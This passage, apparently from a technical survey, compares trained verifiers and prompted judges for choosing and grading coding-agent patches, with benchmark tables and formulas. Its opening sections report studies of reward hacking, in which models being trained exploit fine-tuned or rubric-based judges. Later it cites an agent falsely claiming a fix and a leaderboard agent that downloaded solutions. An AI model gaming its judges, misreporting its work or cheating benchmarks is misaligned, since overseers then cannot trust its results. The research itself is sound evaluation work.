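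Training a judge can make it easier to exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, compared a fine-tuned verifier with its untrained base. Each was used to train another model, rewarding its mathematics answers after checking them against a reference solution. The fine-tuned verifier was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems the model being trained exploited it in all three runs and exploited the base in only one. The fine-tuned verifier more often accepted certain worthless answers that ordinary tests rarely contain.

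GRPO makes this worse on hard problems. If the judge accepts a worthless answer and correctly rejects the other seven in its group, that answer gets an advantage of about 2.5, the largest possible for a group of eight. Lyu and colleagues found no exploitation on easy problems, where good answers also earned rewards. However, they had deliberately trained the model to produce some worthless answers before RL. Without that training, they saw no exploitation within 300 steps. The study is therefore better evidence about which judge is more vulnerable to exploitation than about how often exploitation would occur in practice.

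Prompted judges have the same weakness. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), replacing GPT-4o-mini with the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge reduced exploitation but didn't end it. An author agent that only revises its work after a review has far fewer chances to discover ways to exploit the judge than a model in training. The risk is higher if a pipeline keeps sampling attempts until the judge approves one, or uses the judge's verdicts to train the author agent.

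### From short answers to agent work

A judge with high accuracy on these benchmarks can often tell which of two finished answers is better. This is useful for best-of-N selection, especially if the judge does well on pairs with checkable answers.

Deciding whether to accept a single patch is a different task from ranking two. A benchmark pair normally contains one good answer, but both of an agent's attempts may fail. Suppose a judge scores two broken patches 7 and 5, and the first is closer to working. The ranking is correct, but a pipeline that merges anything above 6 will merge a broken patch. The version of J1 that scores answers separately would get full reward for scores of 7 and 5 or of 3 and 1, so its training doesn't tie any particular score to acceptable work. DeepSeek-GRM and JudgeLRM get some reward for matching exact scores, which should help, but a developer would still have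 to check the threshold on real patches.

The material in agent pipelines is also much longer. JudgeLRM was trained on inputs of at most 1,024 tokens, including both answers, which may not hold even one file from a repository. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that scalar models led on long pieces of writing, while many strong general models had only middling results. An agent's trajectory adds commands, error messages and changes of plan, and the judge may have to connect an early mistake with a failure many steps later. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) still described reasoning-based reward models as under-explored for agents.

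These benchmarks don't check the judge's reasons either, so a high score doesn't show that its criticism would help an author agent revise a patch. *SWE-Critix* trains a verifier on complete coding attempts, which addresses the difference in material but doesn't show whether the verifier's criticism would help with revision.

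## Verifiers trained on test results to choose among coding attempts

J1 and similar judges learned from pairs of finished answers. Verifiers for coding agents can also learn from test results, which show whether a patch works. A developer runs an agent on issues that people have already fixed, then labels each trajectory as a pass or a failure using tests that the agent never sees. A model learns to predict the label from the trajectory alone, so it can estimate whether an attempt has resolved a new issue that has no such tests yet. Developers mostly use these verifiers for best-of-N selection.

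### From test results to a score

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, trained a verifier using 2,438 issues from 11 Python projects. The tests only run in a working copy of each project's software environment, and setting these up took about 200 hours of human work. They ran agents on the issues and kept 1,318 successful trajectories and the same number of failed ones. They then trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder to read a trajectory and output YES if the patch had passed the tests or NO if it had failed.

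To rank attempts they needed a number, so they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two words:

$$\text{score}=\frac{P(\text{YES})}{P(\text{YES})+P(\text{NO})}$$

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. Several later verifiers calculate their scores the same way. A general model can also score attempts without this training, as in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*.

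Test results take little effort to collect once the environment works, and they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the patch. But they label the whole attempt, so they don't show the verifier which step went wrong. They can also be unfair. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) noted that tests from real projects are often too specific and sometimes have nothing to do with the issue. They dropped every issue that no attempt had solved, because the usual cause was unfair tests or a vague description. This probably also removed some issues that were fair but too hard.

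### What best-of-N selection can gain

If each attempt at an issue passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of $N$ attempts passes is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

A perfect verifier would reach this figure. In an invented example, an agent makes eight attempts at each of 100 issues. A verifier approves 85% of passing attempts and 36% of failing ones, roughly the rates of Hu and Chong's final model. The pipeline then submits one of the approved attempts at random.

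| Issues | Chance that an attempt passes | Solved with one attempt | At least one of eight passes | Solved with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 easy | 80% | 16 | 20 | 18.1 |
| 30 hard | 20% | 6 | 25 | 11.1 |
| 50 impossible | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 | 22% on average | 22 | 45 | 29.2 |

The verifier gains 7 of the 23 points that a perfect one would gain. Of all attempts on the hard issues, it approves 17% that pass (0.2 × 0.85) and 29% that fail (0.8 × 0.36). So only 37% of the attempts it approves on these issues pass, however many the agent makes. With 32 attempts per issue, at least one would pass on almost all of the 50 solvable issues, but the pipeline would solve only about 29.

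A numerical score from the verifier can be more useful than a yes or no because it lets the pipeline pick the highest-rated attempt. But the more attempts there are, the more likely it is that a bad one gets a very high score by mistake.

Pan and colleagues tested their verifier on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. Their 32-billion-parameter agent produced these results:

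| Attempts per issue | At least one passes | Verifier's choice passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| 8 | 37.8% | 29.8% |
| 16 | 42.8% | 32.0% |

If all the issues had been equally hard, at least one of 16 attempts would have passed on about 97% of them. The real figure was much lower because the agent had almost no chance of solving many of them. With 16 attempts, the verifier recovered 11.4 of the 22.2 points available, or about half. Doubling the attempts from 8 to 16 added 2.2 points.

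The verifier did best when its training data included the author agent's own attempts. When trained only on trajectories by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it levelled off at around 22%, hardly better than a single attempt. When trained by the same method on a mixture that included the agent's own trajectories, it reached 27% with eight attempts. Stronger models probably fail in different ways from a weaker agent, so their failures are a poor guide to its mistakes.

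### Combining scores with generated tests

A pipeline can also have a model write new tests for the issue and run them on every attempt. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with a verifier that reads the trajectory. Its 32-billion-parameter coding agent resolved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified issues in one attempt. With 26 attempts per issue, at least one passed on 64.4% of issues.

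The trajectory reader was a 14-billion-parameter model trained to output YES or NO. For the other approach, the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter testing agent, which explored the repository and wrote ten tests for the issue. They also ran the project's existing tests, to remove patches that broke something else. The verifiers' choices among the 26 attempts gave these resolve rates:

| How the attempt is chosen | Issues resolved |
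|---|---|
| Trajectory reader | 42.8% |
| Generated and existing tests | 43.7% |
| Both | 51.0% |

The two work well together because they make different mistakes. On most issues, fewer than a fifth of the generated tests could tell the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches apart. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug, and others contained errors that made them reject even the reference fix. On a few issues, up to 10% of the tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones.

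A verifier that reads the agent's trajectory may rely too heavily on the agent's own account. In a failed attempt at an issue in SymPy, a mathematics library, the agent wrote that it had fixed the bug and covered the edge cases. The verifier's attention was concentrated on these statements, and it answered YES. When the researchers trained a verifier that was given only the patch, the resolve rate fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. They took this as evidence that the verifier relies on the agent's comments. But removing the trajectory also removes the output of commands and tests, which is legitimate evidence, so the drop alone doesn't show that the comments mislead the verifier.

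The combined method keeps the attempts that the trajectory reader scores highest, then adds that score to the number of generated tests each attempt passes. The score is never more than 1, so it mostly breaks ties. For example, a patch that passes eight tests with a score of 0.3 gets 8.3 and beats one that passes seven with a score of 0.9. Discarding low-scoring attempts first limits the harm from bad tests, and it raised the resolve rate from 49.8% to 51.0%.

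Extra tests also helped more than extra attempts. With 16 attempts, the method resolved 47.6% of issues. Five more attempts raised this to 48.4%, while five more runs of the testing agent raised it to 49.3% and usually cost much less.

Jain and colleagues list a result of 62.3% for a single attempt by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time. So the trained verifiers made a small open agent much better, but choosing among 26 of its attempts still didn't match one attempt by a frontier model. The paper's main comparison did not include a frontier model choosing among the same 26 attempts.

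### When equal choices hide unequal scores

Both projects judged their verifiers mainly by best-of-N results. Shum and colleagues found that verifiers with similar best-of-N results can perform very differently in RL. Two of their verifiers raised the resolve rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points when choosing among 32 attempts. But when these verifiers supplied the reward for RL, one led to steady improvement and the other caused training to collapse.

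The researchers therefore added two measures. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random passing attempt gets a higher score than a random failing one, where the two can come from different issues. A verifier that scores at random gets 50%. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures whether a score can be read as a probability. The researchers sorted the attempts into ten bins by score and calculated

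$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{share that passed}_m-\text{average score}_m\right|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of attempts in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. If attempts with scores around 0.9 pass only 60% of the time, that bin has an error of 0.3.

A small invented example shows how a verifier can choose well and still have unreliable scores.

| | Score of the passing attempt | Score of the failing attempt |
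|---|---|---|
| Easy issue | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Hard issue | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The verifier picks the right attempt for each issue, so its best-of-N result is perfect. But the passing attempt at the hard issue scores below the failing attempt at the easy one. This puts one of the four pairs of passing and failing attempts in the wrong order, so the AUC is 75%. A pipeline that merges any patch that scores above 0.5 would merge a broken patch for the easy issue and reject a good one for the hard issue.

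The verifier that made RL collapse had an AUC 9.5 points lower than the other verifier's and about three times the calibration error, so the experiment can't show which weakness caused the collapse. Poor ranking, which AUC measures, seems the more likely cause. The RL method compares attempts at the same issue, so an error that raises all their scores equally would cancel out.

The final verifier, SWE-RM, has 30 billion parameters but uses 3 billion for each token. It was trained on about 100,000 trajectories, compared with 2,636 for SWE-Gym's verifier. Shum and colleagues compared it with earlier verifiers, including DeepSWE's, which are improved versions of R2E-Gym's. Each verifier chose among 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash or the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

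| How the attempt is chosen | AUC, Flash | Resolved, Flash | AUC, Max | Resolved, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no choice | | 51.6% | | 67.0% |
| SWE-Gym's verifier | 77.6% | 51.2% | 75.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE's trajectory reader | 75.8% | 53.2% | 74.0% | 66.2% |
| DeepSWE's generated tests | | 54.6% | | 67.6% |
| SWE-RM | 78.3% | 62.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |

The older verifiers hardly helped these newer agents, and choosing with SWE-Gym's gave slightly worse results than taking a single attempt. Much of SWE-RM's advantage may come from accepting longer inputs, up to 256,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, as in SWE-Gym's verifier, only 12.5% of trajectories fitted, and the resolve rate fell from 74.4% to 67.4%, about the same as for one attempt.

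The table also shows that a verifier with a good AUC doesn't always choose well. On Flash's attempts, SWE-Gym's verifier came within a point of SWE-RM's AUC, but the attempts it chose had a resolve rate 10.8 points lower. A verifier can get a high AUC by recognising which issues are easy, which doesn't help it choose between attempts at the same issue. SWE-Gym's verifier also can't score long trajectories, which may explain some of the gap.

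When the verifier was trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories, giving it more attempts to choose from could lower the resolve rate. The researchers' explanation was that a single bad attempt with a mistakenly high score is enough to make the verifier choose wrongly. The best-of-N gains flattened after about 25,000 training trajectories, but the calibration of the verifier's scores continued to improve. A verifier trained on 500 examples had a calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000.

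SWE-RM also helped train an agent. An agent rewarded only for test results reached 51.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Adding SWE-RM's score to the reward raised this to 54.8%, probably because the score distinguishes between attempts that all pass or all fail the tests. The study's main comparison of verifiers again left out prompted frontier models.

### A verifier that searches the repository

Whether a patch works can depend on code that the agent never opened. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter verifier that searches the repository before scoring a patch. The verifier needs a reference patch (a known correct fix), so it can't review work on an issue that nobody has solved. It is meant for training coding agents on past issues when the tests would be too hard to set up.

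The verifier works in three steps:

1. It reads the issue and the reference patch and writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect and what else might break.
2. For each question, a separate copy of the model searches the repository, without changing any files, and returns an answer with evidence.
3. The model reads the answers and both patches and outputs 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The relative probability of 1 is the score.

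GLM-5, a frontier model, followed the same steps to produce the training examples, and the researchers kept only those whose verdict agreed with the hidden tests. In one case from the plotting library Matplotlib, a correct patch looked quite different from the reference. DeepSWE's verifier scored it 0.035, while Dockerless found that the patch covered both places that needed the fix and scored it 0.996.

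Unlike the earlier studies, this one compared trained verifiers with prompted frontier models. The table gives AUC in percent.

| Verifier | SWE-bench Verified (Python) | Multi-SWE-bench Flash (several languages) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym's verifier | 61.0 | 53.7 |
| R2E-Gym's verifier | 64.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSWE's verifier | 66.7 | 62.9 |
| Prompted Kimi-K2.5 | 70.7 | 63.9 |
| Prompted GLM-5 | 73.2 | 62.5 |
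| Prompted GPT-5.4 | 75.9 | 59.5 |
| Dockerless | 81.0 | 72.1 |

The OpenHands critic, which learned from users' outcomes, scored 48.6% on the Python issues, about the same as chance. Prompted frontier models beat every older trained verifier on those issues, although they were also given the reference patch, which those verifiers weren't built to use.

Dockerless beat the best prompted model by 5.1 points on Python and 8.2 on the mixed set. But the prompted models couldn't search the repository, and they answered only 0 or 1. Such binary scores make AUC the same as balanced accuracy, which usually puts a model at a disadvantage against one that gives finer scores. Without any questions or searches, Dockerless reached 78.3% on the Python issues, so searching accounts for about half of its lead there. Measuring what the training added would require giving GPT-5.4 or GLM-5 the same searches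 and the same kind of score.

Dockerless's scores were nearly as useful as real tests for training a 9-billion-parameter coding agent. Zeng and colleagues had Dockerless pick the best 4,000 of 16,000 attempts and trained the agent on them. The agent resolved 60.6% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2% after training on 4,000 random attempts and 60.0% after training on attempts from full test environments. Further RL training brought it to 62.0% with Dockerless as the reward and 62.4% with real tests. Dockerless's searches took only 7.2% of the total time per attempt, most of which went to the coding agent's own work.

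### SWE-Critix: a verdict with an explanation

These verifiers give the author agent no written feedback. Hu and Chong wanted a verifier that gives an explanation as well as a verdict. They started with a public collection of 258,000 attempts at 51,000 issues, all made by Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands agent framework. They discarded attempts that were longer than 64,000 tokens or had no patch, and set aside a fifth of the issues for testing.

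For the SFT stage, GPT-5.5 wrote its analyses by comparing a passing attempt with a failing one, because earlier research had found that models judge better when they can compare. Each analysis summarises what the agent did, classifies its mistakes using a fixed list of types, and explains why the attempt succeeded or failed. Only 10,390 trajectories, 8.7% of the training data, needed an analysis. For the rest, RL used only the test results.

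After SFT, the verifier was only as accurate on the whole test set as approving everything would be. RL then raised its accuracy to 78%. But the issues come from three sources, and the results differ a great deal between them. The figures below come from Hu and Chong's counts.

| Source of issues | Approve everything | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after RL | Recall on failed runs after RL | Balanced accuracy after RL |
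|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 67.8% | 51.8% | 62.4% | 51.8% | 59.6% |
| SWE-rebench | 65.5% | 71.4% | 78.4% | 76.9% | 78.0% |
| SWE-smith | 66.1% | 66.1% | 81.5% | 60.8% | 76.5% |

On the R2E-Gym issues, the final verifier was less accurate than approving every run would have been. Its balanced accuracy was above chance, but it missed almost half of the failed runs, compared with 36% across all three sources. RL lowered its recall on failed R2E-Gym runs from 64.3% after SFT to just over half. Accuracy still rose because the verifier approved many more of the good runs. Hu and Chong suggest that it may have had too little data from this source.

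The researchers separated training and test data by issue but not by repository, so the verifier's training data may include other work on the same projects. The verifier could perform worse on an unfamiliar project or with another agent.

The 533 hours of RL on 128 accelerators come to about 68,000 accelerator-hours, compared with 1,900 for SFT. Shum and colleagues trained SWE-RM in about 20 hours on four servers with Nvidia H100 chips, which is far less compute even allowing for the different hardware. SWE-RM outputs a single word, while Hu and Chong's verifier had to write eight full reviews of each trajectory during RL. It isn't yet clear that the explanations justify the extra compute. Hu and Chong have not yet tested whether the explanations help an agent repair a failed attempt, or how the verifier compares with a prompted frontier model.

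### A critic that writes tests

The trained critic in *ExecCritic* produces a test instead of a verdict, and a separate repair agent revises its patch up to five times to pass it. The critic, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote a test that failed on the original code and passed on the reference fix for 22.2% of SWE-bench Verified issues before training and 62.2% after SFT and RL. Prompted GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 87.8%. Although many of the trained critic's tests were wrong, repair agents resolved nearly as many issues with them as with GPT-5.6 Sol's. An untrained repair agent of the same size as the critic resolved 61.2% of issues without tests, 57.3% with the untrained critic's tests, 64.1% with the trained critic's and 65.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol's. After training, the repair agent resolved 72.6% with the trained critic's tests and 73.5% with GPT-5.6 Sol's. But GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 81.5%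 when it repaired the code itself without generated tests, so the trained pair makes sense mainly for a developer who can't use the larger model or wants to avoid its cost.

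## LLM-as-a-Verifier and Agentic Rubrics: how far a general model gets without training

When Zeng and colleagues compared Dockerless with prompted frontier models, those models could answer only 0 or 1 and couldn't search the repository. Two projects from 2026 show how to remove these limits without training. LLM-as-a-Verifier gets a finer score from a general model, and Agentic Rubrics has a general model study the repository and write a checklist before any patch is judged.

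### An expected score instead of a printed one

When a prompted judge rates an attempt from 1 to 5, it computes a probability for each possible score, and the pipeline normally keeps only the most likely score. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses all the probabilities to calculate the expected score, multiplying each score by its probability and adding up the results.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Printed score | Expected score |
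|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A | 0% | 0% | 5% | 50% | 45% | 4 | 4.4 |
| Attempt B | 0% | 10% | 35% | 50% | 5% | 4 | 3.5 |

The judge prints the same score for A and B, but its probabilities lean towards 5 for A and towards 3 for B, so A has the higher expected score. SWE-Gym's trained verifier already used a simple version of this calculation, with YES counting as 1 and NO as 0.

The full method has a scale of 20 levels, each with its own letter so that a score takes only one token. The model reads two attempts together and scores both. It does this separately for three criteria: whether the attempt meets every requirement, whether the output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure. It also repeats each judgment. An attempt's final score is

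$$R=\underset{c,\,k}{\text{average}}\left[\,\sum_{s=1}^{20}s\cdot p_{c,k}(s)\right]$$

where $p_{c,k}(s)$ is the probability that the model gives to level $s$ in its $k$th judgment on criterion $c$. The sum in brackets is the expected score from one judgment, and the average runs over all the criteria and repeats.

Kwok and colleagues tested each part with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the verifier, on pairs of passing and failing attempts from Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Using 16 judgments instead of one raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 74.7% to 77.5%. Repetition averages out random variation, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes every time. Judging on a single criterion gave between 75.2% and 76.4%, and combining all three criteria gave 78.3%.

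The main experiments used three criteria and eight repeats, so each comparison of two attempts took 24 judgments. Choosing among three attempts takes three comparisons, or 72 judgments. For larger pools, the method compares each attempt first with two others and then with the front-runners. With 20 attempts per task and five front-runners, the chosen attempts solved 66.3% of tasks. Comparing every pair raised this to 67.4% but took twice as many comparisons.

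### Is there information in a tie?

In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to speed up a database query without changing its output. In one attempt, it checked the new query against the original on the real database. In the other, it stopped waiting for the original to finish, ran it on a copy with added indexes instead, and failed the hidden test. When Gemini 2.5 Flash printed scores from 1 to 5, it tied the two attempts in 88 of 100 trials and preferred the right one in the other 12. Expected scores put the right attempt ahead 69 times on the same scale and 77 times on the 20-level scale. Breaking the 88 ties at random would have put it ahead about 56 times, so the probabilities behind the expected scores contained useful information in this case.

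Score-token probabilities may add less on a wider set of tasks. LLM-as-a-Verifier needs these probabilities, but the public interfaces for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 don't provide them. Kwok and colleagues worked around this by having GPT-5.5 write its reasoning about two attempts, then giving that reasoning and the attempts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which supplied the probabilities. With one judgment per pair, the workaround was right 80.1% of the time, against 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own printed scores. But GPT-5.5 gave both attempts the same score on 10.9% of pairs, and the comparison counts these ties as errors. Breaking them by coin toss would raise GPT-5.5's accuracy to about 80.4%. With 16 judgments per pair, the same adjustment gives GPT-5.5 81.6%, against 81.2% for the workaround.

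A stronger reader helped more. With its own reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 74.7% of the pairs right, 5.4 points less than with GPT-5.5's.

The idea has some support from outside agent work. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the expected score was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. With expected scores, judges usually did better without writing out their reasoning first (30 of 40 cases). This is probably because a model that has already argued for a score puts nearly all its probability on that score, so the expected score barely differs from the most likely one.

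### Separating the verifier from the agents

LLM-as-a-Verifier reached 78.2% on SWE-bench Verified and 86.5% on Terminal-Bench V2. The agents that produced the attempts account for most of both scores. The table shows the score for a single attempt and the score that a perfect choice among the same attempts would have reached. It also includes a later test from *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026), in which each model chose among its own attempts. The last column is calculated from the others.

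| Benchmark | Attempts per task | One attempt | Verifier's choice | Perfect choice | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | One each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| Terminal-Bench V2 | Five by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified, later test | Three by MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 75.9% | 82.2% | 6% |
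| SWE-bench Verified, later test | Three by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.6% | 74.3% | 80.6% | 21% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the 76.1% is an average over three different models. Claude Opus 4.5 alone scored 76.8%, so the verifier's practical gain was 1.4 points, or seven of the 500 issues. Terminal-Bench V2 has only 89 tasks, so the gain there was about three tasks. In the later test, the gain for MiniMax-M2.7 was smaller than the variation between runs. The whole procedure cost 3.5 times as much as a single attempt for MiniMax-M2.7 and 4.2 times as much for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

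In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of Terminal-Bench V2's 89 tasks. Correcting them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking. In April, Kwok and colleagues reported a rise from 81.8% to 86.4% for an earlier version of the method, using five attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 in the ForgeCode agent. That figure needs more caution because ForgeCode's agent downloaded solutions from the internet in several of its leaderboard runs, according to Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*.

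The verifier could raise the success rate more when the attempts were weaker. In the test with 20 attempts per task, a single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time, and comparing every pair of attempts raised this to 67.4%. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of issues, the base model solved 23.5%. An ordinary prompted judge raised this to 29.7%, and Kwok and colleagues reached 33.0% with twice the judging budget, so ordinary prompting accounted for about two thirds of the gain.

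None of these coding tests included a trained verifier such as SWE-RM. The paper compares prompted and trained verifiers only in robotics, where the models judged which of two videos showed a robot making more progress. Using the method with eight repeats, Qwen 3.6 35B was right 87.4% of the time, compared with 81.4% for RoboReward-8B, a smaller model trained on about 45,000 robot episodes. With a single judgment, the two were level. Expected scores and repetition also cut the trained model's average error in predicting human ratings from 1.11 to 0.72, so a comparison that used them only with the prompted model would be unfair.

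### A checklist written from the repository

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, gave the reviewer better evidence. Their method has two steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository with the usual tools of a coding agent, for up to 30 turns, and writes a checklist for the issue. The items cover the scope of the edits, the requirements in the issue, shortcuts such as weakened tests, and likely behaviour when the code runs. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3.
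2. GPT-5 reads the issue, the checklist and a patch, and marks each item as met or not. The score is the weight of the items met divided by the total weight. If a patch meets items with weights 3, 3 and 2 and misses one with a weight of 2, it scores 0.8.

The pipeline never runs the patch, and it uses one checklist for every attempt at the issue. Writing the checklist cost an average of $0.245 and grading a patch cost $0.003, so reviewing 16 patches cost about $0.29. Writing and running new tests instead cost $0.52.

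The next table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved by choosing one of 16 patches from each of two small author models.

| How the patch is chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests written by Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Most similar to a patch by Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0% | 49.6% |
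| GPT-5 scores each patch directly | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The checklist beat every alternative, but simply asking GPT-5 for a score achieved 73–81% of the checklist's gain over a random choice. The rule in the second row, which compares the text of the patches and needs no reviewing model, did almost as well as generated tests.

GPT-5 was given only the issue and the patch when it scored patches directly, whereas the checklists were written with access to the repository. When Sonnet 4.5 wrote its checklists without that access, the results fell by 4.0 points to about 36.6% for Qwen3-32B's patches and by 1.4 points to about 52.8% for Qwen3-Coder's. A checklist written without the repository was no better than a direct score for Qwen3-32B's patches, while for Qwen3-Coder's it was still 2.6 points better. The study did not test a reviewer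 that explores the repository and then scores the patches directly, a comparison that would show how much the checklist itself contributes.

For an issue in SymPy's parser, the checklist written without access to the repository included whether the patch targeted the code that handles relational operators. The checklist written with access included whether the patch added a `visit_Compare` method to a particular class. The second item is more specific, so a grader can check it easily, but a correct patch that solves the problem another way would fail it.

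Some checklists reject good work for this kind of reason. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the official tests but scored below 0.7, and had GPT-5 classify the checklist items those patches failed. It judged 54% of the failures useful, usually because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% included items that required one particular fix and items that conflicted with the issue. A checklist with such items can still be used to rank patches, but using it as a gate would send some finished patches back for needless changes.

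### Training a smaller model to write checklists

The quality of the checklist depended heavily on which model wrote it. Choosing among Qwen3-Coder's patches with checklists from Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro resolved about 54% of issues. Checklists from untrained Qwen3-32B resolved about 43%, only a few points better than choosing at random. The choice of grader mattered less, since with Sonnet 4.5's checklists, GPT-5-mini reached 52.6% and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting reached 55.0%.

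Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 2,000 runs in which Sonnet 4.5 wrote checklists. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model to answer YES or NO about a patch, using 4,696 examples labelled by tests. They report that the checklist writer did substantially better than both the trained classifier and the untrained models. This is the study's only comparison with a trained verifier.

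The trained classifier judged the patches itself, whereas the trained checklist writer appears to have relied on GPT-5 for grading, as in the main tests. Part of the checklist writer's improvement was in format, because before training, Qwen3-32B produced a usable checklist for only 74.6% of issues, and a missing checklist scored zero. A later summary, *Agentic Rubrics* (2026), calls the trained writer a proof of concept. The result suggests that a smaller model can take over the expensive step of writing the checklist, but not that it can do the whole review alone.

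### What a fair prompted baseline needs

Zou and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score each action a coding agent proposes. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the reviewer picks one. With MiniMax-M2.7 as the coding agent, the resolve rate rose from 75.5% to 76.9% with the untrained base model as reviewer and 77.2% with the trained one, so most of the gain came from the way the pipeline used the reviewer. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rate rose from 72.6% to 73.6% with the untrained model and 74.3% with the trained one. Training mainly made the reviewer more selective. It asked for alternatives at about 3.5% of steps, compared with 8–13% before training, which saved some of the extra computation.

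Before crediting training for a critic's performance, researchers should test the untrained base model and a current frontier model with exactly the same procedure. Both need the same evidence as the trained critic, including the trajectory, command results and any repository access. If the critic can search for 20 turns before answering, the prompted reviewers should be able to as well.

They also need to express judgments in the same way. Comparing the probabilities of YES and NO from the base model that Hu and Chong tested would have given every attempt a score, including the 9.6% for which the model wrote no readable verdict. The good attempts might then have scored higher than the bad ones even though the model approved both. If a frontier model's interface hides the probabilities, an evaluator can average several printed scores and break any remaining ties at random.

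A developer who trains a critic has thousands of labelled attempts, and can also use some of them to improve a prompted reviewer. They can be used to choose the prompt, as worked examples, and to set the score above which a patch is accepted. None of these attempts should come from the test set. Zou and colleagues chose their threshold for MiniMax-M2.7 on 202 of the 500 issues they later tested on, which may have slightly inflated their result.

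The reviewers should also use equal compute. It is unfair to compare a critic that reviews each attempt once with a prompted model that makes 24 judgments per comparison, or a critic that writes pages of reasoning with a frontier model that gives a single quick answer. The clearest approach is to report the resolve rate at several compute budgets, counting the critic's training. All the reviewers should choose among the same attempts, and the results should include, as baselines, a single attempt, a perfect choice and a simple rule such as picking the patch most similar to the rest. In Raghavendra and colleagues' test, that rule alone added 8 to 11 points. A study that left it out could easily have credited that gain to a trained verifier.

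## Steer, Don't Solve: a small trained critic and a prompted frontier model in the same role

Few of the studies so far tested a current frontier model in the same role as the trained critic. Gandhi and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University did, by having a small trained critic, its untrained base and a prompted Claude Opus 4.6 advise the same coding agents during their runs.

### What the critic reads and writes

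The coding agent runs shell commands through a simple program called mini-SWE-agent and has 150 steps to submit a patch. After every 5 or 10 steps, the critic receives the task, the trajectory so far and its own earlier advice. If this is too long, the pipeline drops steps from the middle and keeps the beginning and the most recent ones. The critic then responds in three parts:

1. It goes through 12 types of error, such as repeating a step or misunderstanding the problem. For each one it detects, it gives a sentence of evidence and a sentence on how to recover.
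2. It classifies the run as on track, in need of correction or in need of critical intervention.
3. It gives one or two sentences of overall guidance.

The agent sees this response before its next step and can follow or ignore it. After step 100, the critic's instructions include a reminder that the agent will lose any work it hasn't submitted by the limit.

The prompt tells the critic to assume that the agent is competent and to step in only on clear evidence, since needless advice can make an agent doubt its own work and loop without making progress. It also forbids commands, code changes and hints about where in the code to look. Gandhi and colleagues reasoned that the agent writes code better than a small critic does, so detailed instructions could replace good decisions with worse ones.

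### Learning from Opus

The training data came from 500 issues that are not in SWE-bench Verified but come from the same projects. Two agents, CWM-32B and Qwen3-Next-80B, attempted the issues while Opus critiqued their work every five steps. The CWM runs produced 4,532 usable critiques and the Qwen runs a similar number. The researchers removed malformed critiques but kept those from failed runs, because an agent can fail despite good advice.

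After SFT, the small critic classified errors much as Opus did, but its guidance was worse. A separate model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judged a sample of 132 critiques. It found 67% of Opus's guidance both correct and specific, but only 29% of the small critic's. Another 53% of the small critic's guidance pointed in the right direction but was too vague, and 18% was wrong.

DPO was meant to close this gap by training on the best and worst of ten sampled critiques. Opus chose the pairs, so this stage also depended on its judgment. The researchers only had enough computing power to apply DPO to the 4-billion-parameter critic.

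### Three critics in one role

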